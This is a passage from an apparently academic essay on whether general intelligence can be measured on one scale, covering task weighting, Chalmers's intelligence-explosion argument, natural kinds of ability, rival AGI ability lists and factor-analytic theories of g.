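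Fourati offers some outside evidence for his measure. It gives GPT-5 24%, which is closer than the ordinary average of 58% to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles, where two versions scored about 18% and 10%. It gives GPT-4 7%, similarly close to the 6% that model scored on a set of very hard reasoning problems. But the percentage of puzzles a model solves depends on how hard the puzzles are, so it need not equal a measure of general intelligence. An easier test might have matched the ordinary average. Fourati argues more convincingly that a system with no lasting memory is worse off than its average suggests, which Hendrycks and colleagues also accept.

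### Why equal weights are not neutral

The reasoning behind equal weights resembles the principle of indifference, an old rule in probability theory. Under this rule, if you have no reason to think any of several possibilities more likely than another, you give them all the same probability. But the result depends on how you divide up the possibilities. Suppose you know nothing about the colour of a stranger's car. If you list the possibilities as red and not red, red gets a probability of one half. If you list them as red, blue and any other colour, red gets one third, even though you have learned nothing new about the car.

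In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a more troubling case. Suppose an equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and you draw a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. Bertrand asked how likely the chord is to be longer than a side of the triangle. If you choose the two endpoints at random, the probability is one third. If you choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, the probability is one half. If you choose the chord's midpoint at random from the area inside the circle, the probability is one quarter. The answers differ because each method treats a different set of possibilities as equally likely.

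The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued in 1973 that Bertrand's problem has a single answer. Since the question doesn't mention the circle's size or position, he thought the answer should not depend on them, and 1/2 is the only answer that does not. A similar condition for tasks, that their weights should not depend on how an evaluator happened to divide them, counts against equal weights. It requires a task to have the same weight as its parts combined, so if arithmetic has the same weight as conversation, addition alone must have less. Indifference between tasks does not supply a quantity that adds up in this way, so the evaluator needs another basis for the weights, such as the hours people spend on each task or the wages they earn for it.

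The problem is also harder for intelligence than for chords. Someone who tosses straws onto a circle on the floor can count how many of the chords are long and see which answer the count supports for that way of tossing them, but no comparable experiment would show that arithmetic should make up 10% of a general intelligence score.

### Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that it is a mistake to think we can rank all intelligent beings, at least roughly, on a single scale from less to more intelligent. They call this view the linear model. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Intelligence is more general when it succeeds across a wider range of goals and environments.

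There are very many possible goals and environments, and an agent can do well in some and badly in others. Most of our plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space, and we can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads. Blaming a language model for failing in a desert without a power source would be like blaming people for performing poorly in the ocean. General intelligence is therefore a matter of degree in many dimensions.

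To turn all those dimensions into one number, someone has to count them and weigh them against each other. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say there is no correct way to do this. If Model X gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. The same problem affects broader abilities than arithmetic and conversation. Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and skill, from fluid intelligence, which is the ability to reason flexibly about new problems. Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no non-arbitrary way to weigh one against the other. They think that trying to give up the human point of view and draw up an unbiased list would either fail outright or produce many different composites with equal claims to be right.

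This would matter less if the abilities rose and fell together, because any reasonable weighting would then give similar rankings. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that they do, even in people, and expect the connections to be weaker still in AI. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines abilities and failures in ways we are not used to. On their view, we can't conclude from one bizarre mistake that a system lacks general intelligence, or from a high IQ score that it has it.

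They also conclude that if intelligence has no single scale, AI need not pass through human level on its way to superintelligence. A climber has to pass the three-quarter mark to reach the summit of a mountain, whichever path she takes, but without a single scale of intelligence there is no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark. A system could go from being worse than us at many things to being better than us at most of them without there being a fact about when it drew level.

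The regrouped scores for GPT-5 support the claim about Models X and Y, since two defensible mergers gave totals more than 17 points apart. But the argument does not rule out every comparison of intelligence, because Models X and Y will give the same ranking where one system dominates another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a similar allowance when they say that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". They are also right that a cut-off for human level would be arbitrary, but many useful words have arbitrary cut-offs. A truckload of sand is clearly a heap, even though nobody can say exactly how many grains make one. Their argument is strongest in the cases that most worry forecasters and policymakers, where a machine is far ahead of people at some tasks and far behind at others.

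### Weights as values

If nothing in the nature of intelligence fixes the weights, they may express what people care about. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue for this view in *Unsocial Intelligence*. They call intelligence a thick concept, which is the philosophers' term for a concept, like "healthy", that both describes and evaluates. Calling someone intelligent partly describes their behaviour and partly approves of it, so anyone who defines or measures intelligence has to decide which behaviour is valuable.

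Their examples come from well-known definitions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance on economically valuable work, which implies that other work is less important. Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks, although Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that these are no harder to test than mental ones. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote in 2023 that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, but admitted that the models were weak at arithmetic and factual accuracy. In effect, they gave both a low weight without explaining why.

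Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that researchers present such choices as technical. They do not regard the choices themselves as mistakes. They think people can legitimately disagree about them, and that the people who will live with the technology should have a say along with the companies that build it.

A defender can accept most of this. The decathlon has four running events, three jumps and three throws, and its scoring tables reflect what athletics officials have chosen to reward. Other officials could have included more throws and produced a different champion, but the published rules still determine who won. Likewise, anyone who accepts Hendrycks and colleagues' weights can check whether GPT-5 scores 57%. But few people think the decathlon winner has the most of some natural quantity called athleticism. If the weights in a definition of AGI have the same status, "57% of AGI" is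 a score under one chosen set of rules.

### Weights that serve a purpose

An evaluator can also choose weights to suit a stated purpose. The 4gravitons blog post *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* argues for an economic purpose. It responds to the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who compared general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed burning things gave off. The post accepts that general intelligence may be no better than phlogiston as a scientific idea, but defends AGI as the idea of a product. "Word processor" isn't a scientific category either, yet people know what a word processor is for, and it transformed office work without doing everything a 1960s secretary did. AGI would similarly be a machine that does enough intellectual tasks well enough that employers stop hiring people for them.

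A purpose of this kind can supply a quantity to base the weights on, which equal weighting lacks. Suppose an accounts office spends 80% of its wage bill on arithmetic and 20% on conversation. With those weights, the machine from the first example scores 80 and the person 64. Splitting arithmetic into addition and multiplication does not change the scores, because the wages for the two parts add up to the wages for the whole. In a call centre that spends 10% on arithmetic and 90% on conversation, the person scores 78 and the machine 45. The two results do not conflict, because one measures usefulness in an accounts office and the other in a call centre.

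A machine's success can change the economic weights used to score it. If the accounts office buys the machine and stops paying people to do sums, arithmetic might fall to 20% of the office's wage bill. The machine's score would then drop from 80 to 50, even though its performance hasn't changed. An evaluator can avoid this by using wages from a fixed year, but must then choose the year. Weights based on wages also leave out unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children.

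The greater difficulty is that economic value is not the same as intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, and reply that the iPhone has generated billions without being generally intelligent. This objection matters to anyone who wants to know whether a machine is as intelligent as a person, though not to someone asking only how AI will affect employment.

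An evaluation may also have more than one purpose. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that one standard would be best for everything Morris and colleagues wanted from their levels of AGI, from assessing risks to measuring progress. For example, skill at finding flaws in software might deserve a high weight in a risk assessment and a low one in a measure of general progress. Weights chosen to suit a purpose therefore work best when the evaluator names one purpose and limits the verdict to it.

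### Rankings that hold under many weightings

Evaluators can also test many sets of weights instead of settling on one. In the first example, the machine leads only if arithmetic gets more than four sevenths (about 57%) of the weight. A reader who would give arithmetic at most half the weight can conclude that the person is ahead without choosing an exact figure.

How often the choice of weights matters is an empirical question. It hardly matters in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), which uses language models to rate more than 19,000 work tasks and averages the ratings of about 22 tasks to give each occupation an AI score. The paper's main method weights each task by its relevance to the occupation. Weighting the tasks equally, or by their importance or frequency, produces occupation scores that correlate with the originals at 0.995 or more, where 1 would be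 perfect agreement.

The weights mattered more in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), which compares models by their effects on people, such as whether they support creativity or encourage emotional dependence. Weighting its component benchmarks equally changed parts of the ranking. The model GLM-5.2 came near the bottom on the combined positive measures but had the best positive results on the creativity benchmark. The paper recommends publishing the separate results and tests of other weightings alongside any total.

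Neither case concerns human-level intelligence, but together they suggest that weights matter little when the competitors have similar strengths and weaknesses, and a great deal when one excels where another fails. Comparisons between people and current AI systems are of the second kind. Testing other weights on the same list of tasks isn't enough, because an evaluator can also change the result by changing the list. A thorough test would vary both the weights and the list, and regrouping GPT-5's scores is a first step towards that.

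### Chalmers's argument without a measure of intelligence

People may not need a measure of intelligence for some of the purposes they want one for. For example, in *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) examines the argument that machines more intelligent than people would design still more intelligent machines, leading to an intelligence explosion. The argument usually assumes that intelligence is one thing that we can compare across systems. Chalmers grants that the assumption may be false and rebuilds the argument without it.

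His version needs two capacities. The first, G, must be self-amplifying, meaning that systems with more of it are better at creating systems with more of it. His example is programming ability. The second, H, is something we care about that increases along with G, such as a particular kind of reasoning. Suppose we can create a system whose G is δ times ours, where δ is greater than 1. If the ability to create systems with G grows at least in proportion to G, that system can create another whose G is at least δ times its own. After n steps, G has reached at least δⁿ times our level. If G grows by 10% each generation, it takes 49 generations to pass a hundred times our level. H rises too, provided that large enough increases in G always bring some increase in H. The argument works without adding a score for programming to a score for conversation, or deciding whether a system is intelligent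 overall.

The argument has other weak points. It assumes that improvements do not shrink from one generation to the next, and Chalmers regards doubt about this assumption as perhaps the most serious doubt about the argument's structure. Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that such assumptions about growth lack adequate support and that Chalmers's defence of them fails. The argument also assumes that G and H rise together. Chalmers stresses that abilities that are correlated in people may not be correlated in machines, though he adds that the correlation needs to hold only in some type of system that we could build. Programming is itself a collection of tasks, so comparing two systems' programming ability can raise the splitting problem again on a smaller scale.

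None of these objections is a reason to bring back a single measure of intelligence. Someone worried about an explosion in programming ability should measure programming ability and find out what else increases with it. This approach does not support human-comparison definitions, because it does not use them, but it weakens the complaint that we could not reason about the risks of advanced AI without a single scale.

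## Whether ability categories mark real divisions

An evaluator would not have to choose how to group tasks if abilities came in natural groups. If memory and reasoning were as distinct as gold and copper, researchers could discover how many categories there are, and merging two of them would be a mistake. The evaluator would still have to justify how much weight to give each category.

Philosophers describe this hope with an image from Plato. In the *Phaedrus*, Socrates says that a good thinker divides things at their natural joints, unlike a clumsy butcher who hacks through the bone. If there is a joint between memory and reasoning, the two differ whether or not any psychologist tests for them. Memory tasks would also share something that explains why success at one predicts success at another.

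### Similarity and grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman thought that similarity could not reveal real divisions between abilities, though grouping similar tasks is the obvious way to look for them. In a 1972 essay, quoted in the philosophy blog post Evolving Thoughts' *Similarity* (2010), he called similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". Any two things are alike in endlessly many ways, so calling them similar is uninformative until someone says in what respect. Repeating a telephone number seems more like recalling a shopping list than like proving a theorem if the respect is retention, but it is also like proving a theorem because both require keeping symbols in the right order. Sorting tasks by similarity therefore depends on first choosing which respect matters, and that choice already determines the categories.

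Plato knew of the difficulty. In another dialogue, as Evolving Thoughts points out, Protagoras says that even white resembles black in some way. He adds that it isn't fair to call things alike because of one small resemblance, but gives no rule for deciding which resemblances are large.

Biologists once tried to do without such a rule. In the 1960s and 1970s, numerical taxonomists hoped that computers could classify organisms objectively by calculating their overall similarity from many measurements, ignoring theories about which features mattered. According to Evolving Thoughts, the method produced far too many classifications, because different variables gave different groups. The biologists also had to decide how similar two organisms must be to belong together. Bacteriologists tended to choose 70%, while others chose 90%, 95% or even 99%. The algorithms are still useful for comparing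 genetic sequences, but they did not find natural divisions by themselves. Someone who sorted mental tasks by overall similarity would also have to choose which variables to use and how similar tasks in the same group must be.

Goodman's best-known argument concerns prediction. An object is "grue" if someone examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Yet the two generalizations predict different colors for an emerald first dug up in 2031. We all expect it to be green, and Goodman's puzzle is what justifies that expectation.

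Objecting that the definition of "grue" mentions a date does not help, because a definition of "green" can mention one too. Let "bleen" apply to blue things examined before 2030 and to green things not examined before then. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise.

Ability categories can have rivals that fit the same evidence. Suppose a system reasons if it draws valid conclusions on any subject, and is a patchwork reasoner if it draws them on every subject already tested and guesses on the rest. A system that has passed every reasoning test to date fits both descriptions. Nobody takes the patchwork description seriously for a person, but it is a reasonable suspicion about a machine whose training data may include the published tests. Questions on new subjects can weaken that suspicion but cannot logically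 rule it out, because those subjects then count as already tested.

### The ugly duckling theorem

In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved the ugly duckling theorem, which makes the doubt about similarity precise. It implies that a duckling is as similar to a swan as one swan is to another if every possible property counts equally.

Take a human, a chimpanzee and a language model, and treat each property as the class of things that have it. Three things can form eight classes, including the empty one:

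| Members of the class | A property that picks them out |
|---|---|
| None | Being a teapot |
| Human | Cooking dinner |
| Chimpanzee | Having feet that can grip a branch |
| Language model | Running on computer chips |
| Human and chimpanzee | Having a heart |
| Human and language model | Writing English sentences |
| Chimpanzee and language model | Not being human |
| All three | Being younger than the dinosaurs |

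The human and the chimpanzee share exactly two classes, the class of those with a heart and the class of all three. The human and the language model also share two, as do the chimpanzee and the language model, so no pair is more alike than any other when likeness is measured by the number of shared classes.

The result holds for any number of things. With n things there are 2ⁿ possible classes, and every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² of them, because a class containing the pair may include or leave out each of the other n − 2 things. If we add an octopus, there are sixteen classes and each pair shares four.

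Humans and chimpanzees share lungs, blood and a spine as well as a heart, but these properties count only once in the theorem because they all pick out the same class among the three things being compared. Counting them separately would require a rule for when two properties are different, which raises the problem of counting tasks again. Adding a fish, which has a heart but usually no lungs, would separate those two properties, but it would also double the number of classes that every other pair shares.

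Only a ranking of properties breaks the tie. If having a heart counts three times as much as any other property on the list, the human's similarity score is 4 with the chimpanzee and 2 with the language model. If writing English then counts five times as much, the score with the language model rises to 6.

The theorem also applies to tasks. Repeating a telephone number backwards can be grouped with naming the capital of Peru, under "memory", or with planning a route, under something like "mental control". Logic gives no reason to prefer the first grouping.

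The theorem assumes that all classes count equally, and people who believe in natural kinds deny this. It therefore does not prove that nature has no real divisions, but it does mean that those people need to explain which properties count for more, and why.

### Accounts of natural categories

W. V. Quine took up Goodman's puzzle in "Natural Kinds" (1969), where he said that we expect the next emerald to be green because green emeralds form a kind. A green emerald and a blue one could both be grue, but they would resemble each other less than two green ones do. He also found it remarkable that a notion as basic as similarity had such dubious scientific standing. He thought natural selection gave us a rough sense of similarity, which worked well enough to keep our ancestors alive, and that science corrects it. For example, a marsupial mouse looks more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo,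 but biologists group it with the kangaroo. A mature science can describe the relevant structure directly and no longer needs the notion of similarity.

On this view, our feeling that recalling a name and recalling a route are both "remembering" is only a starting point. To apply the category to machines, researchers would need a theory of why a machine that succeeds at one should succeed at the other. With such a theory, they might well stop using the word. A language model draws some facts from numerical settings fixed during training and others from the text in its prompt. There may be no more reason to call both "memory" than to call a marsupial mouse a mouse, since the two animals look alike but are not closely related.

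David Lewis held that some properties are objectively more natural than others. The most natural ones, such as mass and electric charge, belong to fundamental physics. Other properties are more natural the more simply they can be defined in terms of the fundamental ones. This ranking gives Lewis a reason to count some pairs of objects as more similar than others, even though, by Watanabe's theorem, any two objects share equally many properties.

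For "memory" to rank highly on Lewis's account and apply to machines, it would need a fairly simple definition that covers both brains and computers. A physical definition would be an enormous list of unrelated mechanisms. A functional definition can be short, for instance that past events leave a state that guides later behaviour, but a light switch satisfies that too, and each condition we add to exclude light switches makes the definition longer. Lewis's account is therefore better at dismissing patchwork reasoning, whose definition includes the definition of reasoning and more, than at choosing between two sensible lists of abilities.

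Serpico (2018) explains in *What Kind of Kind Is Intelligence?* that Richard Boyd thought a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together, and that properties without such a mechanism are only a set. Boyd was thinking of biology, where kinds seldom have exact definitions. For example, a tiger can lack stripes and a leg and still be a tiger.

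On Boyd's account, evaluators who want to treat memory as a kind in machines would first need evidence of a cluster of properties, for example that systems that store more information also retain it longer and retrieve it more accurately. They would then need to find out what holds the cluster together. Finding such a mechanism in the human brain would not be enough, since a computer might show the same cluster for another reason or no cluster at all. Serpico notes a weakness in the theory, which is that it does not specify whether the mechanism is internal or external, or whether it involves one cause or several. A critic and a defender could therefore agree on all the facts about a machine and still disagree about whether its memory is the same kind of thing as ours.

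John Dupré's "promiscuous realism" accepts that there are real divisions in nature but denies that any one set of them is best. Botanists long put garlic in the lily family, but cooks have no reason to group it with lilies. Each classification follows real features of the plants and serves a different purpose. On Dupré's view, "reasoning" can apply to machines once someone states a purpose and shows that the category supports predictions useful for that purpose. A hospital choosing a diagnostic assistant might need to separate reasoning about causes from reasoning about probabilities, while a software company might not.

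This is the easiest of the four accounts to satisfy, and it can accommodate the ugly duckling theorem because the purpose determines how properties are ranked. But it gives up the original hope of finding a single set of categories in nature. If several sets are equally real, an evaluator who gives each category a tenth of the total still has to choose which set to use. Boyd's account is more useful to someone who wants to settle the list by evidence, because it ties each category to a discovery that researchers could make or fail to make.

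### Intelligence as a kind

The same accounts apply to intelligence as a whole. Serpico examines the view, common in the psychology of mental testing and in behavioural genetics, that intelligence is a single general ability that people have in different amounts. On that view intelligence resembles height, and it is odd to ask whether height is a natural kind, because height is a property that members of a kind, such as tigers, have.

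He therefore makes the best case he can using Boyd's account. The IQ score stands for a cluster of properties, which are subtest scores, the mental processes behind them and perhaps some biological features. The mechanism is g, the general factor that summarises the correlations among people's test scores. This version improves on the comparison with height because it allows two people to reach the same IQ in different ways, one with a large vocabulary and the other with a talent for puzzles.

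The case for treating intelligence as a kind depends on whether g is a real mechanism or only a statistical summary, and Serpico reports that psychologists disagree. If there is no such mechanism, the properties behind an IQ score are merely a set. He concludes that there is no need to treat intelligence as a kind of any sort, and suggests that researchers study particular processes instead. He compares intelligence with the speed at which an animal escapes from predators. We can measure that speed and rank animals by it, but a geneticist would do better to study the traits that contribute to it. He also quotes Han van der Maas and colleagues, who compare intelligence with health and point out that health has no location in the body and no genes of its own.

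The argument works against anyone who assumes that a single score must measure a single thing. It is weaker as an argument that intelligence is not a kind, because Boyd allowed mechanisms with several causes. If a larger vocabulary helps a child reason, and better reasoning helps her learn words, the two abilities might stay correlated without a general ability causing both. This mutual reinforcement would be a mechanism of a sort, though a machine that acquired vocabulary and reasoning separately would lack it.

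The comparison with health also suggests that a concept can be useful without naming a natural kind. Coelho Mollo, in *Intelligent Behaviour*, defends the concept of intelligence on this basis. He calls a system intelligent if its behaviour is, often enough, general (appropriate in a variety of circumstances), flexible (adjusted when circumstances change), goal-directed (suited to the system's goals) and adaptive (informed by what it has learned from past dealings with the world). He takes these four features from definitions that researchers in several fields already use. He says the concept's usefulness does not settle whether intelligence is a natural kind.

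A notion of intelligence still has to be useful. Coelho Mollo tests such a notion by whether it picks out phenomena that other notions miss, and on that basis rejects the idea that nearly every organism is intelligent to some degree. Researchers who already describe bacteria as having simple forms of cognition learn little by adding that bacteria have a low level of intelligence.

However, his approach provides no way to group tasks. Generality requires behaving appropriately in different circumstances, and he grants that nobody can determine precisely which circumstances are different. A program that plays ten variants of chess might be coping with ten circumstances or with one. Someone who gives up natural kinds must decide by asking which answer is more useful, and for whom.

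### The debate over cognitive ontology

Perhaps the real divisions lie below the level of intelligence, between the particular processes that Serpico recommends studying. Neuroscientists call the inventory of such processes a cognitive ontology, and they disagree about whether the present one is right. Many of its entries, such as memory, attention and emotion, are everyday words much older than brain science.

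The best evidence for real divisions between abilities comes from people with brain damage. Some people with amnesia cannot remember what happened an hour ago but still improve with practice at reading mirror-reversed words. Burnell and colleagues cite research of this kind when they separate memory for skills from memory for facts and events. This looks like a real division, but it splits the single category "memory". Damage to the hippocampus, which is essential for remembering events, can also make it hard to imagine new scenes. Some remembering may therefore have more in common with imagining than with remembering a skill such as riding a bicycle.

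Brain scans give a more confusing picture. Broca's area, on the left side of the frontal lobe, is famous for its role in speech, but it also becomes active in tasks that involve music or hand movements. The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack has warned against arguing backwards from an active region to a mental process. Suppose a region is active in 20% of experiments on language and 8% of other experiments. If we start out thinking it equally likely that a task involves language or doesn't, seeing activity in the region raises the probability of language to

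0.20 / (0.20 + 0.08) ≈ 71%.

If only one task in ten involves language, the figure is about 22%. An active "language area" is then weak evidence of language.

Some researchers conclude that neuroscience needs new terms for what a brain region contributes to all the tasks it takes part in. Michael Anderson, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, argues that the brain constantly reuses the same regions in different combinations, so we should not expect each mental process to have its own region. Others reply that a category can be real without having its own region. Two banks can keep the same accounts, one in ledgers and the other on a computer, even though no part of the ledgers corresponds to a part of the computer.

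Anyone who wants to apply "memory" to machines has to give something like this last reply, since a language model has no hippocampus. The reply is fair, but if the category doesn't depend on brain structure, evidence about the brain is no longer enough to show that the category is natural. Its defender needs separate evidence that the tasks in it belong together in machines.

### Two lists of ten

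One practical test of whether ability categories are natural is to compare the lists that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2025 and Burnell and colleagues published in 2026. Both teams began with research on human minds, but they sorted abilities differently.

| Ability | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A domain worth 10% | Outside the ten faculties |
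| Working memory | A domain worth 10% | One of six executive functions |
| General knowledge | A domain worth 10% | Part of memory |
| Solving unfamiliar problems | A domain worth 10% | Part of problem solving |
| Planning | 1%, within on-the-spot reasoning | One of six executive functions |
| Theory of mind (working out what others believe or want) | 2%, within on-the-spot reasoning | Part of social cognition |
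| Metacognition | No category | A faculty |

Some of these differences are only in how the same skills are grouped. Hendrycks and colleagues have no category for social ability, but they test social skills in other categories: inferring other people's beliefs falls under reasoning, recognising facial expressions under visual processing, and showing empathy under common sense. Burnell and colleagues group most such skills under social cognition.

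The teams give different accounts of working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as one of three memory domains. Burnell and colleagues consider the name misleading and define working memory as the ability to manipulate information for a purpose, such as rotating an image in the mind. They say it coordinates memory, attention and sometimes reasoning. Repeating a telephone number backwards therefore belongs with memory on one list and with planning on the other, a choice that the ugly duckling theorem left open.

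Whether speed counts as part of intelligence can affect the verdict on an AI system. Hendrycks and colleagues divide speed into ten parts, each worth 1% of the total score. These include reaction time, reading speed and pointer control, which can be tested by drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. GPT-5 earned three of the ten points, partly because it processed images and sound slowly. Faster hardware could therefore raise its total score without improving any of its answers. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten categories because it depends on hardware in this way. They accept, though, that speed is partly cognitive, because good problem-solving strategies save time. They also accept that it matters in practice, since a self-driving car must spot hazards quickly.

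Counting speed as a separate domain makes little difference to GPT-5's score. Its published total is 57%, and its average across the other nine domains is 60%. But a system that answered every question correctly and took a day over each could reach the 99th percentile on all ten of Burnell and colleagues' faculties if the tests had no time limits. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, it could score at most 90%, so it would not be an AGI.

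Metacognition could produce the opposite result. For Burnell and colleagues, it includes judging how likely one's answer is to be right, noticing one's own errors and telling when one has studied something enough. The closest match in Hendrycks and colleagues' list is a component for avoiding invented facts, worth 4%. The sample question is about Napoleon's campaign in South Africa, and the correct response is that there wasn't one. A system might pass that component and still misjudge how confident to be about a forecast or a difficult proof. In principle, it could score 100% on the 2025 list and fall below the human median on metacognition in the 2026 list, which Burnell and colleagues would count as a significant weakness.

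A geologist's map and a motorist's map of the same country draw different lines, and both can be accurate. The two lists of abilities also serve different purposes. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a total that would show how far a system is from AGI, whereas Burnell and colleagues wanted to diagnose strengths and weaknesses, and they expect their taxonomy to change. Both lists can be useful for describing a system, but they would conflict as definitions of AGI, because some possible systems would meet one standard and not the other. Dupré's pluralism can accommodate this only if "AGI" means something different for each purpose.

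The disagreement also does not prove that there are no natural categories of ability. In 1789 the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier published a list of 33 simple substances that included light, heat and lime. Other chemists had different lists, yet chemical elements existed. Agreement between the two teams would have been weak evidence for natural categories, since both relied on much of the same psychology.

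Chemists settled their list of elements by trying to break substances down. In 1808, Humphry Davy showed that lime contains a metal, calcium. The nearest equivalent for abilities is to change one and see which others change with it. Both papers contain hints of how this might work. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 the same score for holding text in working memory, and noted that GPT-5's better handling of long texts appeared under reading instead. This suggests that the boundary between those two domains is not clean. Burnell and colleagues admit that learning and memory are hard to separate, but describe failures that would distinguish them. A system that can recall old facts but cannot take in a correction has a problem with learning, while one that takes in the correction and later loses it has a problem with memory. If engineers could regularly repair one of these faults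 without affecting the other, that would be evidence that learning and memory are separate abilities.

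## Whether human ability categories fit machines

Psychologists found their categories of ability mostly by giving many tests to many people and looking at which scores tended to be high or low in the same people. They relied on such comparisons because they can't repair one of a person's abilities and see which others improve. The ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues use come from this research. Whether these domains suit machines depends on what the patterns in people's scores show about a mind, and on whether machines' scores follow the same patterns.

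### How factor analysis works

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. A correlation measures this tendency on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship between the scores. The average correlation across a wide range of mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023). Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the positive manifold.

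Imagine that four tests correlate as follows:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Digit memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Digit memory | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

Factor analysis is a way to find a smaller set of numbers that would reproduce the table. Here one number for each test, called its loading on a single factor, is enough: 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for puzzles and 0.5 for digit memory. Multiplying any two tests' loadings gives their correlation, so vocabulary and arithmetic correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the differences in people's scores on that test that the factor accounts for, which is 64% for vocabulary and 25% for digit memory. The average over the four tests is 43.5%, which is typical of human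 tests, where the general factor, or g, usually accounts for 40 to 50%.

A single factor does not always fit. If arithmetic and puzzles had correlated at 0.60, no set of four loadings would have reproduced the table, and an analyst would have added a narrower factor shared by those two tests. Psychologists have found many such factors. In 1993 John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 sets of test results and arranged human abilities in three levels. CHC theory combines his scheme with earlier work by Raymond Cattell and John Horn. It has g at the top, about 16 broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle, and many narrow abilities such as induction at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues derived their ten domains from the middle level.

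They report that by the 2000s the designers of almost all the major clinical intelligence tests were following CHC theory, explicitly or implicitly. That makes results from different tests easier to compare, but it also makes the newer tests weaker evidence for the theory, because their designers chose questions to fit it.

### Four explanations of the same correlations

Spearman thought g was a kind of mental energy that every test draws on and that people have in different amounts. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) calls this supposed cause psychological g and distinguishes it from psychometric g, which is only the statistical pattern. At least three theories accept the pattern without assuming this cause.

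The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that overlapping tests can produce a general factor without any general ability. Suppose there are six unrelated bits of skill, and a separate coin toss decides whether a person has each one. Test A uses bits 1 to 4, test B uses bits 3 to 6, and test C uses bits 1, 2, 5 and 6. A person's score on a test is how many of its bits they have. Any two tests share two of their four bits, so every pair correlates at 2/4 = 0.5. Factor analysis yields a general factor with a loading of about 0.71 on each test, although no bit contributes to all three.

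With enough bits, Thomson's model can reproduce the whole table above. The correlation between two tests is the number of bits they share, divided by the square root of the product of the numbers they use. Suppose there are 10,000 bits, and chance determines which of them each test uses: 6,400 for vocabulary, 4,900 for arithmetic, 3,600 for puzzles and 2,500 for digit memory. Vocabulary uses 64% of all bits, so it should use about 64% of arithmetic's 4,900, or 3,136. The correlation between the two tests is then

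3,136 / √(6,400 × 4,900) = 3,136 / 5,600 = 0.56.

The other five correlations match as well. Someone who has only the table can't tell whether it comes from one ability or from 10,000.

Mutual reinforcement between abilities, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 under the name of mutualism, can also produce the pattern. Suppose a child's final vocabulary equals her talent for words plus a quarter of her talent for reasoning, and her final reasoning equals her talent for reasoning plus a quarter of her talent for words. If the two talents vary equally and independently among children, the final abilities correlate at

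(2 × 0.25) / (1 + 0.25²) ≈ 0.47,

which is close to the human average.

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory (2016) resembles Thomson's, but the overlap is not random. Nearly every demanding test requires certain executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions, and these act as bottlenecks. A person who loses track of the task halfway through will fail at both long division and understanding a complicated paragraph, however good she is with numbers or words.

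The four theories have different implications for whether human ability categories fit machines. If Spearman was right, we should ask whether machines have anything like the general ability he proposed. If Thomson was right, machines' scores will group as ours do only if the tests overlap in the same way for them. On the mutualist theory, the human pattern depends on how children develop, and engineers do not train machines that way. On Kovacs and Conway's theory, a machine would need the same bottlenecks as humans, but a program that can store many intermediate results might never lose track where we do.

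### Trade-offs within one mind

In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that there is any general intelligence, artificial or natural. She argues that different problems call for different abilities, which can conflict. For example, young children learn quickly and flexibly, but their rapidly changing minds make them poor long-term planners. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist, adds that intelligence tests reflect what a culture values at the time. Today's schoolchildren can learn calculus and programming, which were beyond almost everyone a few hundred years ago, but that doesn't make them more intelligent than their ancestors.

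Psychometricians reply that g is, in Krakauer's summary of the evidence, a strong predictor of job performance, educational attainment and health. Different sets of tests, constructed independently, also yield versions of g that correlate at more than 0.95, so g is unlikely to be an accident of one set of questions.

Gopnik and the psychometricians can both be right, because g reflects positive correlations across people, which are compatible with trade-offs between one person's abilities. For example, people who type faster than others often make fewer mistakes too, because practice improves both speed and accuracy, but a typist who speeds up usually makes more mistakes. The predictive success of g also doesn't show that a single ability is at work, since a count of Thomson's bits could predict school results equally well.

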